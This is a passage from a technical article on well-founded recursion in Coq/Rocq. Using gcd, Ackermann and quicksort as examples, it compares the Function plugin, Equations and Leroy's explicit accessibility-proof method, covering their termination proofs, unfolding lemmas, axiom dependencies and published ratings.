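Nothing here is recursive. The library file Recdef, from Coq, adds a function that applies such a body a given number of times, in essence:

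```
Fixpoint iter (n : nat) (F : A -> A) (def : A) : A :=
  match n with
  | O   => def
  | S m => F (iter m F def)
  end.
```

For gcd, A is the type `nat -> nat -> nat`, and `def` is an arbitrary function that takes over when the iterations run out. The arguments 48 and 18 give the following results:

| k | `iter k gcd_F def 48 18` |
|---|---|
| 0 | `def 48 18` |
| 1 | `def 18 12` |
| 2 | `def 12 6` |
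| 3 | `def 6 0` |
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 |

From the fourth iteration on, the result is 6 whatever `def` is. A function terminates on an input if enough iterations of its body give a result that depends neither on `def` nor on further iterations. The plugin states this as the type of a lemma, `gcd_terminate`:

```
gcd_terminate : forall a b : nat,
  {v : nat | exists p : nat,
     forall k : nat, p < k ->
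     forall def : nat -> nat -> nat, iter k gcd_F def a b = v}
```

Bertot's *General Recursion*, a web page that accompanies a Coq textbook, gives the same specification in a correction to the book. The condition p < k is needed because, without it, the equation would have to hold for k = 0, where `iter` returns `def`, so v would have to equal `def a b` for every function `def`.

A value of this type is a number v together with a proof about v. The plugin defines gcd by keeping the number:

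```
Definition gcd (a b : nat) : nat :=
  match gcd_terminate a b with exist _ v _ => v end.
```

### How the plugin proves termination

The work is therefore in building `gcd_terminate`. The code that does this is in recdef.ml, part of Coq 8.15 in OCaml's *package coq*. Rocq 9.1.1 still exports the same main entry point, according to OCaml's later *package rocq-runtime*. The proof for gcd is as follows.

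1. The plugin applies the proof of `well_founded lt` to b, which gives an accessibility proof for b. It then starts a recursive proof with this accessibility proof as the decreasing argument.
2. It goes through the body of gcd. At each `match` it splits the proof into cases and records an equation between the matched term and the pattern. The hypothesis b = S n in the decrease obligation comes from here.
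3. The branch for 0 contains no recursive call, so v is a. Whenever k is at least 1, the outermost application of `gcd_F` returns a and ignores `def`.
4. In the other branch, the plugin uses the recursive proof for the arguments b and a mod b. This requires an accessibility proof for a mod b, which `Acc_inv` provides once the user has proved the decrease obligation. The outcome is a number v' and a bound p'.
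5. The branch returns v' as its own result, with the bound S p'. If k is greater than S p', then k is S k' for some k' greater than p'. One step of `iter` turns `iter k gcd_F def a b` into `iter k' gcd_F def b (a mod b)`, which equals v'.

If a branch contains several recursive calls, the plugin takes a number at least as large as each of their bounds and adds one.

The plugin goes through this proof twice. The first time, it leaves the goals about decrease and well-foundedness open and combines them into one conjunction, `gcd_tcc`, for the user to prove. Unless the flag `Function_raw_tcc` is on, it splits the conjunction and tries `auto` on the parts. After the user closes `gcd_tcc`, the plugin repeats the termination proof and uses `gcd_tcc` to prove the goals it had left open. If the user closes `gcd_tcc` with `Qed`, the plugin makes `gcd_terminate` opaque too, and `gcd` does not compute.

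Evaluating `gcd 48 18` runs the proof by recursion on the accessibility proof for 18, much as `Fix` does. It never runs `iter`, which occurs only in the statement about `v`.

The equations from step 2 are convenient when a program tests a boolean. Rocq represents `if` as a `match`, and `Function` records an equation for every `match` in the body, so the outcome of the test is available without the conversion that Program requires.

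### The unfolding equation without an axiom

The plugin next proves the unfolding equation:

```
gcd_equation : forall a b : nat,
  gcd a b = match b with
            | 0 => a
            | _ => gcd b (a mod b)
            end
```

With `Function`, the user proves `gcd a 0 = a` by rewriting with `gcd_equation` and finishing with `reflexivity`. Pennings needs a long proof with `fix_sub_eq` to show the same for the Program version.

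The proof of the equation depends on the freedom to choose k and `def`. Suppose b is not zero. The lemma `gcd_terminate` gives one bound for the arguments a and b and another for b and a mod b. Let m be at least as large as both, and choose gcd itself as `def`, which is possible now that gcd exists. Then:

```
gcd a b         = iter (S (S m)) gcd_F gcd a b
gcd b (a mod b) = iter (S m)     gcd_F gcd b (a mod b)
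```

One step of `iter` turns the right-hand side of the first line into that of the second, so gcd a b equals gcd b (a mod b), as the equation requires.

Both sides use the same function, `iter (S m) gcd_F gcd`, for the recursive call, so the user does not have to prove a premise like that of `fix_sub_eq`. That premise required an axiom for bodies that return a function. Some of these bodies cannot occur here, because the plugin's OCaml source rejects a recursive call inside a `fun` in a well-founded definition.

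### What Function leaves in the environment

With the equation in hand, the plugin generates the graph and the induction principles. The graph of gcd, `R_gcd`, relates a, b and a result r by two rules:

```
R_gcd a 0 a
if b <> 0 and R_gcd b (a mod b) r, then R_gcd a b r
```

The first rule gives `R_gcd 6 0 6`, and three uses of the second lead from there to `R_gcd 48 18 6`. The finished definition consists of these objects:

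| Object | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `gcd_F` | the body, with a parameter for the recursive call | states what one iteration does |
| `gcd_tcc` | the conjunction of all obligations | supplies the user's proofs to the plugin |
| `gcd_terminate` | a result v for each input, with a proof that enough iterations give v | contains the actual computation |
| `gcd` | the first component of `gcd_terminate` | the function that the user calls |
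| `gcd_equation` | the unfolding equation | unfolds one call in a proof |
| `R_gcd` | the graph, as an inductive relation | gives the induction and inversion principles their cases |
| `R_gcd_correct`, `R_gcd_complete` | proofs that `R_gcd a b r` holds exactly when r is gcd a b | connect the function with its graph |
| `gcd_ind`, `gcd_rec`, `gcd_rect` | the functional induction principle for `Prop`, `Set` and `Type` | induction along the recursive calls |

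For a structural function, `Function` generates the same objects except `gcd_tcc`, `gcd_terminate` and `gcd_F`. Some users therefore have reason to write `Function` even where `Fixpoint` would accept the definition. If the user gives no annotation, the command defines a non-recursive function and also omits the equation.

### Proving gcd correct

Pennings defines `is_gcd a b x` to mean that x divides both a and b and that every common divisor of a and b divides x. The claim to prove is `is_gcd a b (gcd a b)`. Ordinary induction on b gets stuck, because its hypothesis is about the predecessor of b, whereas gcd calls itself on a mod b. The generated principle has the right hypothesis. In simplified form it is:

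```
gcd_ind : forall P : nat -> nat -> nat -> Prop,
  (forall a b, b = 0 -> P a 0 a) ->
  (forall a b, b <> 0 ->
     P b (a mod b) (gcd b (a mod b)) ->
     P a b (gcd b (a mod b))) ->
  forall a b, P a b (gcd a b)
```

There is one premise for each branch of the program, and the second has an induction hypothesis for the recursive call. The third argument of P is the result, so a property can relate the output to the inputs. The tactic `functional induction` applies this principle and cleans up the goals:

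```
Lemma gcd_correct (a b : nat) : is_gcd a b (gcd a b).
Proof.
  functional induction (gcd a b).
  - apply is_gcd_0.
  - apply is_gcd_step. assumption.
Qed.
```

The first goal is `is_gcd a 0 a`, which holds because every number divides 0. The second goal has the hypothesis `is_gcd b (a mod b) (gcd b (a mod b))` and follows from `is_gcd_step`, the lemma that `is_gcd b (a mod b) x` implies `is_gcd a b x`. Pennings leaves the proof of this lemma as an exercise and closes it with `Admitted`, so his theorem depends on it as an axiom until someone proves it.

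The exercise is not hard. If x divides both b and a mod b, it also divides a, because a is the sum of a mod b and a multiple of b. By the same identity, every common divisor of a and b divides a mod b, and so divides x by hypothesis. Pennings has already proved both facts about divisors as separate lemmas.

The related tactic `functional inversion` works on a hypothesis about a function's result. From `gcd a b = 6`, it would produce two cases, one where b is 0 and a is 6, and one where b is not 0 and `gcd b (a mod b) = 6`.

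The order of a function's arguments can affect the quality of its induction principle. The manual recommends putting rigid parameters first, meaning those that stay the same in every recursive call. Its example is addition by recursion on n, where `plus m n` is better than `plus n m` because m never changes. This advice doesn't apply to gcd, because both arguments change.

### Programs that Function cannot handle

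The body must be a tree of `match` expressions with applications only at the ends of the branches. If Rocq accepts a definition but the plugin cannot construct its graph, it issues the warning "Cannot define graph" and defines the function without an induction principle. For well-founded recursion, the plugin's source also has error messages for local recursive functions in the body and for a `match` applied to an argument.

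`Function` does not support partial application of the function being defined either. The manual illustrates this with a definition that passes `wrong` to `map` without an argument:

```
Function wrong (C : nat) : nat :=
  List.hd 0 (List.map wrong (C :: nil)).
```

This is a poor example, because `wrong C` calls `wrong C` again and would never terminate. The manual's error message actually comes from the guard condition, which fails because the argument of the recursive call is C and not a part of C. A better example is a function `size` on trees whose nodes hold lists of subtrees, with `map size l` in its body. It terminates, but it still passes `size` to `map` unapplied. The termination proof needs each recursive call and its arguments to obtain a result and a bound for that call, and here the calls take place inside `map`.

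Nested recursion, as in f (f n), fails for a similar reason. To prove that the outer call decreases, the user would need a fact about the value of f n, which the plugin offers no way to state before f exists. In Program, the result type can include a bound on the value, which the decrease proof can then use.

`Function` supports mutual recursion only for structural functions. With `wf` or `measure`, Rocq reports "Cannot use mutual definition with well-founded recursion or measure". Even for structural functions, the generated principles are not mutual. In the manual's example, `tree_size` for trees and `forest_size` for lists of trees call each other, but `tree_size_ind` has no induction hypothesis about the forest inside a tree. A separate command, `Functional Scheme`, generates a principle that includes these hypotheses, with one property for trees and another for forests. It also works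 on functions defined with `Fixpoint`, although `Function` generally produces smaller principles.

According to the manual, `Function` does not yet handle "dependent cases" when the recursion is not structural. These are `match` expressions in which the result type varies by branch, as in many programs on lists whose type records their length. Pattern matching on such dependent types can also prevent the plugin from generating the graph.

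### Legacy status

The Rocq 9.1 manual classifies FunInd as "legacy functionality" and recommends Equations for new code, since Equations is more powerful and provides most of FunInd's features. However, FunInd is not deprecated, and the developers do not plan to remove it yet. They say that porting code to Equations can be difficult because the two plugins generate different induction principles. A proof by `functional induction` depends on the cases and hypotheses of the generated principle, so it may need changes even where the function is easy to translate.

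## Equations: pattern-matching clauses with derived reasoning rules

Equations, which the Rocq manual recommends over `Function` for new code, lets users write a function as a list of clauses, one for each pattern of its arguments. Sozeau's first version, from 2010, was a prototype built on fragile scripts in Coq's tactic language. *Equations Reloaded* (Sozeau and Mangin, 2019) presents a complete rewrite. It compiles the clauses to a term for the kernel, then derives equations and a functional induction principle from them.

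### A single obligation for gcd

In Equations, gcd has two clauses:

```
From Equations Require Import Equations.

Equations gcd (a b : nat) : nat by wf b lt :=
  gcd a 0 := a;
  gcd a b := gcd b (a mod b).
```

The annotation `by wf b lt` puts the decreasing term first and the relation second, the reverse of the order in Program and `Function`. If patterns overlap, the first matching clause applies, so in the second clause b is a successor, S n. In Pennings's session, this definition leaves one obligation:

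```
n - snd (Nat.divmod a n 0 n) < S n
```

This is the decrease obligation `a mod S n < S n` after Equations has unfolded the library's definition of `mod`. Rocq's linear arithmetic tactic, `lia`, proves it without any lemma about remainders, because `n` minus any natural number is at most `n`.

The user does not have to prove that `lt` is well-founded. Equations finds the proof through Rocq's type classes, a mechanism that searches a database of registered instances. The class is called `WellFounded`, and a user who has a proof `wf_R` for another relation R can register it:

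```
Instance wfR : WellFounded R := wf_R.
```

Coq's tutorial on well-founded recursion gives a search as an example. Given a function f from numbers to booleans and a proof that f is true somewhere, the program tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds such a number. Its argument grows at every call, so `lt` can't serve as the relation for the recursion. The tutorial instead makes S m smaller than m whenever f is false for every number up to m. Under this relation, nothing is smaller than a number where f is true. That number is therefore accessible, and so are its predecessors, down to 0. The proof that f is true somewhere is needed to show that the relation is well-founded.

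### From clauses to a kernel term

Equations first looks for a splitting tree, which records the order in which the program inspects its arguments. The tree for gcd has one split:

```
split on b
  b = 0     result: a
  b = S n   result: gcd (S n) (a mod S n)
            where gcd : forall a' b' : nat, b' < S n -> nat
```

While it builds the tree, Equations treats the function being defined as one more variable. Its type starts as `forall a' b' : nat, b' < b -> nat`, so every recursive call needs a proof that the second argument decreases. When Equations splits on b, it replaces b with S n in this type too. Program must add an equation between b and the pattern to put the same information in the obligation.

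Equations then translates the tree into a Rocq term. A split becomes a case analysis, and the recursion becomes either an ordinary `fix` or a call to `FixWf`, a combinator that recurses on an accessibility proof.

Case analysis is harder for inductive families, which are types with an index that varies from value to value. An example is `vector A n`, the type of lists of length n. Sozeau and Mangin define a safe lookup function whose position has type `fin n`, a type with exactly n elements:

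```
Equations nth {A n} (v : vector A n) (i : fin n) : A :=
  nth (cons x _) fz := x;
  nth (cons _ v) (fs i) := nth v i.
```

The definition has no clause for the empty vector, because i would then have type `fin 0`, which has no elements. The kernel requires a proof that this case is impossible. Both constructors of `fin` build elements of `fin (S k)`, so Equations derives the equation 0 = S k and refutes it. In the second clause, it derives m = k from S m = S k, which makes the recursive call on v and i well-typed. Both steps use the no-confusion property, which states that different constructors build different values and that one constructor builds equal values only from equal arguments. `Derive NoConfusion` proves this property for a given type.

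Some definitions also need uniqueness of identity proofs, which says that any two proofs of the same equation are equal. This is provable in Rocq for `nat` and other types with decidable equality, but not for all types. By default, Equations rejects definitions that need the principle. A user who sets `Equations With UIP` can either prove it for the type in question or assume it as an axiom. With the axiom, according to Sozeau and Mangin, the function is no longer guaranteed to compute inside Rocq.

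### Subterm relations and lexicographic orders

`Derive Subterm` defines the relation between a value of an inductive type and its parts, including parts of parts, and proves that relation well-founded. It also works for inductive families, where the derived relation compares pairs of an index and a value. The pairs are needed because a `wf` annotation takes a relation on a single type, while the tail of a vector of type `vector A (S n)` has type `vector A n`. If the annotation gives no relation, Equations searches for one registered for the type of the decreasing term, including derived subterm relations.

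Recursion on a derived subterm relation computes exactly as structural recursion would, because the accessibility proof for a value has the same shape as the value. In the 2019 version, the derivation did not handle types that contain lists of themselves. Sozeau and Mangin's example is a type of terms in which a function is applied to a list of arguments. The derived relation would leave out the members of that list, so they define the relation by hand, with an extra rule for list members.

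Well-founded recursion can be useful even where the guard condition would suffice. In 2013, Daniel Schepler showed that the guard condition of the time contradicted certain extensionality axioms, one of which users had long believed to be safe. The condition counted a `match` as smaller whenever all its branches were, even if the `match` also converted the result from one type to another. The developers' fix also rejects some harmless definitions. Definitions by well-founded recursion avoid this problem because the guard condition does not check their own recursive calls.

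Ackermann's function needs the lexicographic order on pairs, which `lexprod` builds from two orders:

```
Equations ack (i j : nat) : nat by wf (i, j) (lexprod _ _ lt lt) :=
  ack 0 j := S j;
  ack (S i) 0 := ack i 1;
  ack (S i) (S j) := ack i (ack (S i) j).
```

Equations finds the well-foundedness proof and proves all three decrease obligations automatically. In the last clause, the inner call keeps S i and reduces S j to j. The outer call reduces S i to i, so its decrease proof doesn't need a bound on the inner call's value.

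### Equations, graph and induction principle

For gcd, Equations leaves the following objects in the environment:

| Object | Content |
|---|---|
| `gcd` | the compiled function |
| `gcd_equation_1` | `gcd a 0 = a` |
| `gcd_equation_2` | `gcd a (S n) = gcd (S n) (a mod S n)` |
| `gcd_unfold` | a non-recursive copy of the body that calls the finished `gcd` |
| the unfolding lemma | `gcd a b = gcd_unfold a b` |
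| the graph | an inductive relation between arguments and results |
| `gcd_elim` | the functional induction principle, which Equations calls an elimination principle |

Equations derives `gcd_unfold` from the splitting tree by replacing the variable for the recursive call with the finished function and dropping the decrease proofs. Each leaf of the new tree gives one of the numbered equations. For `nth`, the first numbered lemma instead proves that a lookup in the empty vector cannot occur, so it closes any goal that contains such a call.

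The numbered equations go into a rewriting database named after the function. Coq's *Tutorial Equations* describes the tactic `simp`, which rewrites with this database and then runs a proof search:

```
Lemma gcd_0 (a : nat) : gcd a 0 = a.
Proof. simp gcd; reflexivity. Qed.
```

The principle `gcd_elim` has the same two cases as `gcd_ind` from `Function`, with b written as 0 and S n. The tactic `funelim` applies it and simplifies the goals, so the correctness proof has almost the same script as before:

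```
Lemma gcd_correct (a b : nat) : is_gcd a b (gcd a b).
Proof.
  funelim (gcd a b).
  - apply is_gcd_0.
  - apply is_gcd_step. assumption.
Qed.
```

`simp` is unnecessary here because `funelim` has already replaced each call with the right-hand side of its clause. `simp` is useful when a goal contains other calls, such as calls to a second function that the proof compares with the first.

`funelim` runs forever on `ack i j`, which the tutorial on well-founded recursion describes as a known issue. The tutorial instead applies `ack_elim` directly, which proves `j < ack i j` in one line. This works only if the arguments are distinct variables. For `ack 1 j`, the principle would generalise 1 to an arbitrary `i` and create cases unrelated to the claim, so the tutorial uses ordinary induction on `j` with `simp ack`.

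Equations also supports local functions. For example, tail-recursive list reversal has a wrapper that calls a local function `go` with an empty accumulator. The generated induction principle takes one property for the wrapper and another for `go`, so a single induction proves both. The user must supply the invariant for `go`, which is that `go l acc` equals the reverse of `l` followed by `acc`. Equations also allows mutual well-founded recursion, but the user must manually encode the functions as a single function.

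Sozeau and Mangin note that Equations lacked a counterpart to `functional inversion` in 2019.

### Functional extensionality in the unfolding lemma

The compiled gcd contains no axiom, but its unfolding lemma depends on functional extensionality by default. As with `fix_sub_eq`, this is because the two sides of the equation use different accessibility proofs.

Equations solves this once for all functions by proving that any two accessibility proofs for the same element are equal. An accessibility proof for x stores a function that returns a proof for each smaller y. By induction, two such functions return equal proofs for every y, and the axiom of functional extensionality then makes the functions themselves equal. The clause equations and `gcd_elim` rest on the unfolding lemma, so they also depend on the axiom. `Function` proves its own `gcd_equation` without an axiom, so porting a file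 from `Function` to Equations can add an axiom dependency.

Users can avoid the functional extensionality axiom by turning off the flag `Equations With Funext`, which is on by default. Equations (2019), the announcement of version 1.2beta2, introduces this flag. With the flag off, Equations tries to prove a premise like that of `fix_sub_eq` for the particular function body. If the automation fails, the user proves the premise, and Equations derives the remaining lemmas as usual. Sozeau and Mangin's paper, published five months after the announcement, still lists this option as future work.

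The default seems to have stayed the same since. In late 2024, *Remove funext from Equations* (Liu, 2024) added `Unset Equations With Funext` to a Coq development, which would have been pointless if the flag had already been off. The changelog for version 1.3.2, released in March 2026, doesn't mention the flag. So in current versions, the lemmas for a well-founded definition very probably still depend on functional extensionality unless the user turns the flag off. `Print Assumptions gcd_elim` shows whether `gcd_elim` depends on it in a given installation.

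Pennings lists Equations as a method that uses no axioms. This is true of his function, but under the default setting his correctness theorem would depend on functional extensionality through the induction principle.

### Facts that get lost on the way to a recursive call

A terminating function can still produce a false decrease obligation if the obligation lacks a fact from the surrounding program. The tutorial on well-founded recursion has two examples.

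In the first, a function f returns either `None` or `Some p` with p smaller than its argument, and the program follows f from a starting element a until it gets `None`. Equations inspects an intermediate result such as `f a` in a `with` clause. In the branch for `Some p`, the user has to prove that p is smaller than a, which follows from `f a = Some p`. But this equation is not among the hypotheses. Program and `Function` would have recorded it. In Equations the user wraps the value in a small function:

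```
Definition inspect {A} (x : A) : {y | x = y} := exist _ x eq_refl.
```

Matching on `inspect (f a)` with the pattern `exist _ (Some p) e` gives the same branch and a proof `e` of `f a = Some p`. This works because the type of `inspect (f a)` contains an equation with `f a` on the left, and the match changes only the right side.

The second example compares two trees whose nodes hold lists of subtrees. The program passes the recursive function to `eqList`, which compares two lists element by element:

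```
Equations? eqRT (eq : A -> A -> bool) (t u : RoseTree) : bool
    by wf (sizeRT t) lt :=
  eqRT eq (leaf a) (leaf b) := eq a b;
  eqRT eq (node ts) (node us) :=
    eqList ts us (fun t' u' => eqRT eq t' u');
  eqRT eq _ _ := false.
```

The obligation is to prove that t' is smaller than `node ts`, where t' is an arbitrary tree. This is false if, for example, `ts` is empty and t' is a leaf. The tutorial calls it obviously true, since `eqList` applies its argument only to members of `ts`, but the obligation does not include the assumption that t' is a member of `ts`.

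The remedy is to change the function that goes through the list. The tutorial's `eqList'` takes a comparison function with an additional argument, a proof that the element belongs to the first list:

```
eq : forall x : X, In x l -> X -> bool
```

The recursive call then becomes `fun t' Hin u' => eqRT eq t' u'`, and the obligation has the hypothesis `In t' ts`. The remaining proof, that a member of a list of numbers is less than one plus the sum of the list, is easy.

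Sozeau and Mangin do the same for `map`. Their `mapIn` passes a membership proof with each element, and they prove that it equals the ordinary `map` when the function ignores the proof. Because membership is a proposition, extraction erases these proofs. They use `mapIn` to define substitution on the terms with argument lists, and Equations proves the decrease obligations automatically from hints about the subterm relation.

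### Obligations and transparency

Besides decrease obligations, Equations creates an obligation for each underscore that the user writes in place of a proof if Rocq cannot fill it in. Coq's *Equations and Obligations* warns against using an underscore for data, since the automation may insert any value of the right type.

Equations first runs a solving tactic on each obligation. This tactic also simplified the goal for gcd into its odd form. Users can extend it, for instance with `lia`:

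```
#[local] Obligation Tactic :=
  simpl in *; try Tactics.program_solve_wf; try lia.
```

With this setting, Equations accepts the tutorial's subtractive gcd, whose recursive calls decrease x + y, without a manual proof. If the tactic simplifies too much, the attribute `#[tactic="idtac"]` turns it off for one definition and shows the original goals.

The user can prove the remaining obligations in two ways. One is to use the plain `Equations` command and prove them one by one with `Next Obligation`, as in Program. The tutorial suggests ending with `Fail Next Obligation`, which serves the same purpose as `Final Obligation`.

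The alternative is `Equations?`, which opens a single interactive proof with one goal per remaining obligation. Version 1.2beta introduced it as an experimental mode (Equations, 2019). If no goals remain, `Equations?` still opens a proof, which the user must close, and Rocq prints a warning. Before version 1.3, this case caused an error, according to *Equations 1.3 beta release*.

The user closes the proof with `Qed` or `Defined`. The tutorials use both, and Pennings found that his `gcd` function evaluates to 6 even when the obligation is opaque.

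By default, the tactics `unfold`, `simpl` and `cbn` do not unfold functions defined with Equations, which keeps accessibility proofs and other compiled code out of the user's goals. The functions are not opaque in the sense of `Qed`, and `reflexivity` can still prove an equation by evaluating the function. `Global Transparent f` lets `unfold` work on `f`, and `Set Equations Transparent` does the same for all later definitions. For `simpl` and `cbn`, the user also needs an `Arguments` command that specifies when to simplify a call.

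*Equations 1.3.2 for Rocq 9.2* (Sozeau, Pédrot and colleagues, 2026) adds an attribute, `[obligations]`, and a global setting, `Set Equations Obligations`. Their names suggest that they control whether open holes become obligations, the attribute for one definition and the setting for all later ones, but the release notes do not describe the effect. The release also lets goals take their names from named holes in the program.

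## Recursion on an explicit accessibility proof, and how the methods compare

Program Fixpoint, `Function` and Equations all recurse on an accessibility proof that the user never sees. At the CoqPL workshop in January 2024, Leroy proposed that users instead make this proof an ordinary argument of the function, which needs no extension of Rocq. He settled on this method after 20 years of using and teaching a mixture of `Fix`, `Function` and Program Fixpoint.

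### gcd with one more argument

The starting point is the gcd that Rocq rejects as non-structural. Leroy adds an argument `ACC`, a proof that b is accessible, and recurses structurally on it. The recursive call on b and a mod b then also needs an argument of type `Acc lt (a mod b)`. The term `lt_wf (a mod b)` has this type, but the guard condition rejects it because it is not a part of ACC. Leroy's reliable way to get a part of ACC is to call `Acc_inv`, which leaves only the decrease obligation to prove:

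```
Lemma gcd_oblig (a b : nat) (NE : b <> 0) : a mod b < b.
Proof. apply Nat.mod_upper_bound. assumption. Qed.

Fixpoint gcd_rec (a b : nat) (ACC : Acc lt b) : nat :=
  match Nat.eq_dec b 0 with
  | right NE =>
      let smaller := gcd_oblig a b NE in
      gcd_rec b (a mod b) (Acc_inv ACC smaller)
  | left _ => a
  end.

Definition gcd (a b : nat) : nat := gcd_rec a b (lt_wf b).
```

Rocq infers that ACC is the decreasing argument. The guard checker must unfold `Acc_inv` to check that it takes ACC apart and returns a piece of it. The lemma `gcd_oblig` can be opaque because its proof of a mod b < b is only passed as an argument to that piece.

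Leroy's own wrapper compares a with b and passes the larger number as the first argument. The function terminates without this step, and Pennings leaves it out, as in the wrapper above.

A lemma that produces the accessibility proof itself has to be transparent. An example is in *Module Fixpoints*, a course file by Leroy that computes the least fixed point of a monotone function F on an ordered type. The program starts from the smallest element and applies F until the result stops changing. It terminates if the type has no infinite ascending chain, so the relation for the recursion counts larger elements as "smaller". The decrease proof also needs the fact that x is at most F x, which does not hold for every x. The function `iterate` therefore takes this fact as another argument, `PRE`, next to the accessibility proof `acc`. If x and F x differ, with `NE` as the proof, it makes this recursive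 call:

```
iterate (F x) (iterate_acc x acc PRE NE) (iterate_le x PRE)
```

The proof of the lemma `iterate_acc` calls `Acc_inv` and ends with `Defined`, because the guard checker needs access to that call. The lemma `iterate_le`, which proves that F x is at most F (F x), ends with `Qed`.

### Proving gcd_rec correct

With Pennings's predicate `is_gcd` and his two lemmas about it, the correctness proof takes a few lines:

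```
Lemma gcd_rec_correct :
  forall b a (ACC : Acc lt b), is_gcd a b (gcd_rec a b ACC).
Proof.
  induction b using (well_founded_induction lt_wf).
  intros a ACC. destruct ACC as [g]. simpl.
  destruct (Nat.eq_dec b 0) as [E | NE].
  - subst b. apply is_gcd_0.
  - apply is_gcd_step. apply H. apply gcd_oblig. assumption.
Qed.
```

Well-founded induction on b provides the hypothesis `H`, which states the claim for every y smaller than b, with any a and any accessibility proof for y. Next, `destruct ACC` replaces ACC by `Acc_intro b g`. Since Rocq unfolds a recursive function only when its decreasing argument starts with a constructor, `simpl` can now unfold one call. In the recursive case the goal contains

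```
gcd_rec b (a mod b) (g (a mod b) (gcd_oblig a b NE))
```

and `H` applies to it because `H` covers every accessibility proof. For this reason a and ACC come after b in the statement, and the user must not introduce them before the induction.

Since the function recurses on ACC, induction on ACC looks like the more natural choice. Leroy warns that it quickly runs into the usual problems with dependent induction. The claim mentions ACC, as an argument of `gcd_rec`, and the type of ACC mentions b. But the induction principle that Rocq generates for `Acc` by default only proves properties of the element:

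```
Acc_ind : forall (T : Type) (R : T -> T -> Prop) (P : T -> Prop),
  (forall x : T, (forall y : T, R y x -> Acc R y) ->
                 (forall y : T, R y x -> P y) -> P x) ->
  forall x : T, Acc R x -> P x
```

Here P takes x but not the proof that x is accessible, so `is_gcd a b (gcd_rec a b ACC)` does not have the form `P b`. The `Scheme` command can generate a stronger principle, but its induction hypothesis covers only the accessibility proofs stored inside ACC. Leroy's script avoids the problem by putting `forall ACC` inside the claim, so that the claim is a property of b alone.

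The script also needs no axiom. The library lemma `Fix_eq` unrolls a function defined with `Fix` in much the same way, but it has an extensionality premise like that of `fix_sub_eq`. Unfolding `gcd_rec` requires no such premise, because the unfolded call keeps the accessibility proof that came out of ACC, so there is no need to show that a different proof would give the same result.

That question does come up for the wrapper. To prove `gcd a b = gcd b (a mod b)` for nonzero b by unfolding, the user has to relate a call that uses a proof from inside `lt_wf b` to one that uses `lt_wf (a mod b)`. This requires a lemma that `gcd_rec a b ACC1` equals `gcd_rec a b ACC2` for any two proofs. For gcd, the same induction proves the lemma without axioms, using `destruct` on both proofs. The user has to write this proof, whereas `Function` and Equations generate their unfolding lemmas. Many developments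 don't need the equation. As Pennings points out, `is_gcd` determines the result, so further properties of gcd can be proved from the correctness theorem.

### A design pattern, with quicksort as the example

Herman Geuvers and Pennings turned Leroy's method into a general pattern for definitions and proofs in *A systematic approach to "Well-founded recursion done right"*, which they presented at the RocqPL workshop in January 2026. Pennings's tutorial, written under Geuvers's supervision, works through the steps on quicksort.

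1. Write the function as if Rocq accepted general recursion. Quicksort takes the first element x of the list, filters the remaining elements into those at most x and those greater than x, and sorts both lists.
2. Choose the decreasing argument and a relation. For quicksort these are the list and `lt_len`, which compares lists by length. The library lemma `well_founded_ltof` proves that `lt_len` is well-founded.
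3. Add the argument `ACC`, put `Acc_inv ACC _` into each recursive call, and change `Fixpoint` to `Program Fixpoint`.
4. State each decrease obligation as a separate lemma, prove it, and register it as a hint for `auto`.
5. Check that Rocq now accepts the definition with no obligation left open.

The result is:

```
Program Fixpoint qs_rec (l : list nat) (ACC : Acc lt_len l) : list nat :=
  match l with
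  | [] => []
  | x :: xs =>
      qs_rec (filter (geb x) xs) (Acc_inv ACC _) ++
      x :: qs_rec (filter (Nat.ltb x) xs) (Acc_inv ACC _)
  end.
```

A single lemma proves both decrease obligations, since `filter f xs` is shorter than `x :: xs` for any test `f`. Registering the lemma as a hint also helps in later proofs, where applying the induction hypothesis to either filtered list requires the same inequality, and `auto` proves it.

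This `Program Fixpoint` has no `wf` or `measure` annotation, so Program only turns the two underscores into obligations. The function remains an ordinary structural `Fixpoint` on ACC. With `{wf lt_len l}`, Program would have built the function with `Fix_sub`, and the user would need `fix_sub_eq` to unfold it. The obligations here can end with `Qed`, like the one in Pennings's gcd, because they are about list lengths and don't mention the function being defined.

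Proofs also follow a pattern, in which the user adds `forall ACC` as the last quantifier of the claim, performs well-founded induction on the list, destructs ACC and simplifies. Pennings proves in this way that the output is sorted. He admits the other half of correctness, that the output is a permutation of the input, and leaves its proof as an exercise. His proof of sortedness uses this admitted lemma to show that sorting a filtered list introduces no new elements. Both halves of the tutorial's final theorem therefore depend on an admitted statement, although the definition of quicksort uses no axioms. The missing proof is short, because the tutorial already proves that the tail of the list is a permutation of the two filtered lists joined together, and the induction hypothesis applies to each filtered list.

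Pennings's last example needs a relation made for the algorithm. The function `tree_to_vine` flattens a binary search tree so that no node has a left child. If the root has a left child, the function rotates the tree and calls itself on the result:

```
T (T t1 a t2) b t3   becomes   T t1 a (T t2 b t3)
```

A rotation leaves the number of nodes unchanged, so the size of the tree cannot be the measure. Pennings counts only the nodes and empty leaves in the subtrees that hang to the left of the path from the root down its right children. This number falls by exactly one at every recursive call, because a rotation moves node a onto the path and the other kind of call steps past a node whose left subtree is an empty leaf.

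### Leroy's and Pennings's ratings

Leroy judges a method by whether programmers can read the definition, whether users can easily prove properties after defining the function, whether the definition and proofs avoid axioms, and whether extraction gives OCaml that looks natural and does no extra work. His ratings are:

| Criterion | Tactics | `Fix` | `Function` | Program Fixpoint | Equations | Explicit ACC |
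|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible definition | bad | passable | good | good | good | good |
| Ease of proof | passable | passable | good | bad | good | good |
| No axioms | good | bad | good | bad | good | good |
| Legible extracted code | bad | good | good | bad | bad | good |

"Tactics" means building the function interactively in proof mode, so the source contains a proof script instead of a program. Of the five existing methods, only `Function`, the legacy tool, does well on every criterion.

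Pennings rates four of the methods and reports one difference from Leroy. He considers definitions with an explicit ACC merely adequate to read, because of the auxiliary arguments. This seems fair, since `Acc_inv ACC _` appears twice in the middle of the algorithm in `qs_rec`, and a reader who doesn't know the method has to learn that it doesn't affect the result. Leroy's higher rating makes more sense to someone used to `Fix`, where the whole body has to be an argument of a combinator.

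Leroy rates Equations and his own method equally for proofs, whereas Pennings finds proofs with an explicit ACC somewhat more involved, though easy to follow. Pennings notes that the accessibility argument makes goals distractingly long even for gcd, so he hides it in his editor. He leaves out tactics and `Fix` because he considers them clearly inferior to the other methods. He rates the legibility of definitions with `Fix` as poor, while Leroy rates it as passable.

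The two sets of ratings agree on axioms, but they are too favorable to Equations, because its generated lemmas depend on functional extensionality by default. They are also too harsh on Program Fixpoint, since the gcd defined with it has an unfolding equation that needs no axiom. Leroy's complaint about `Fix` is more precise because it concerns only functions that return another function after the recursion.

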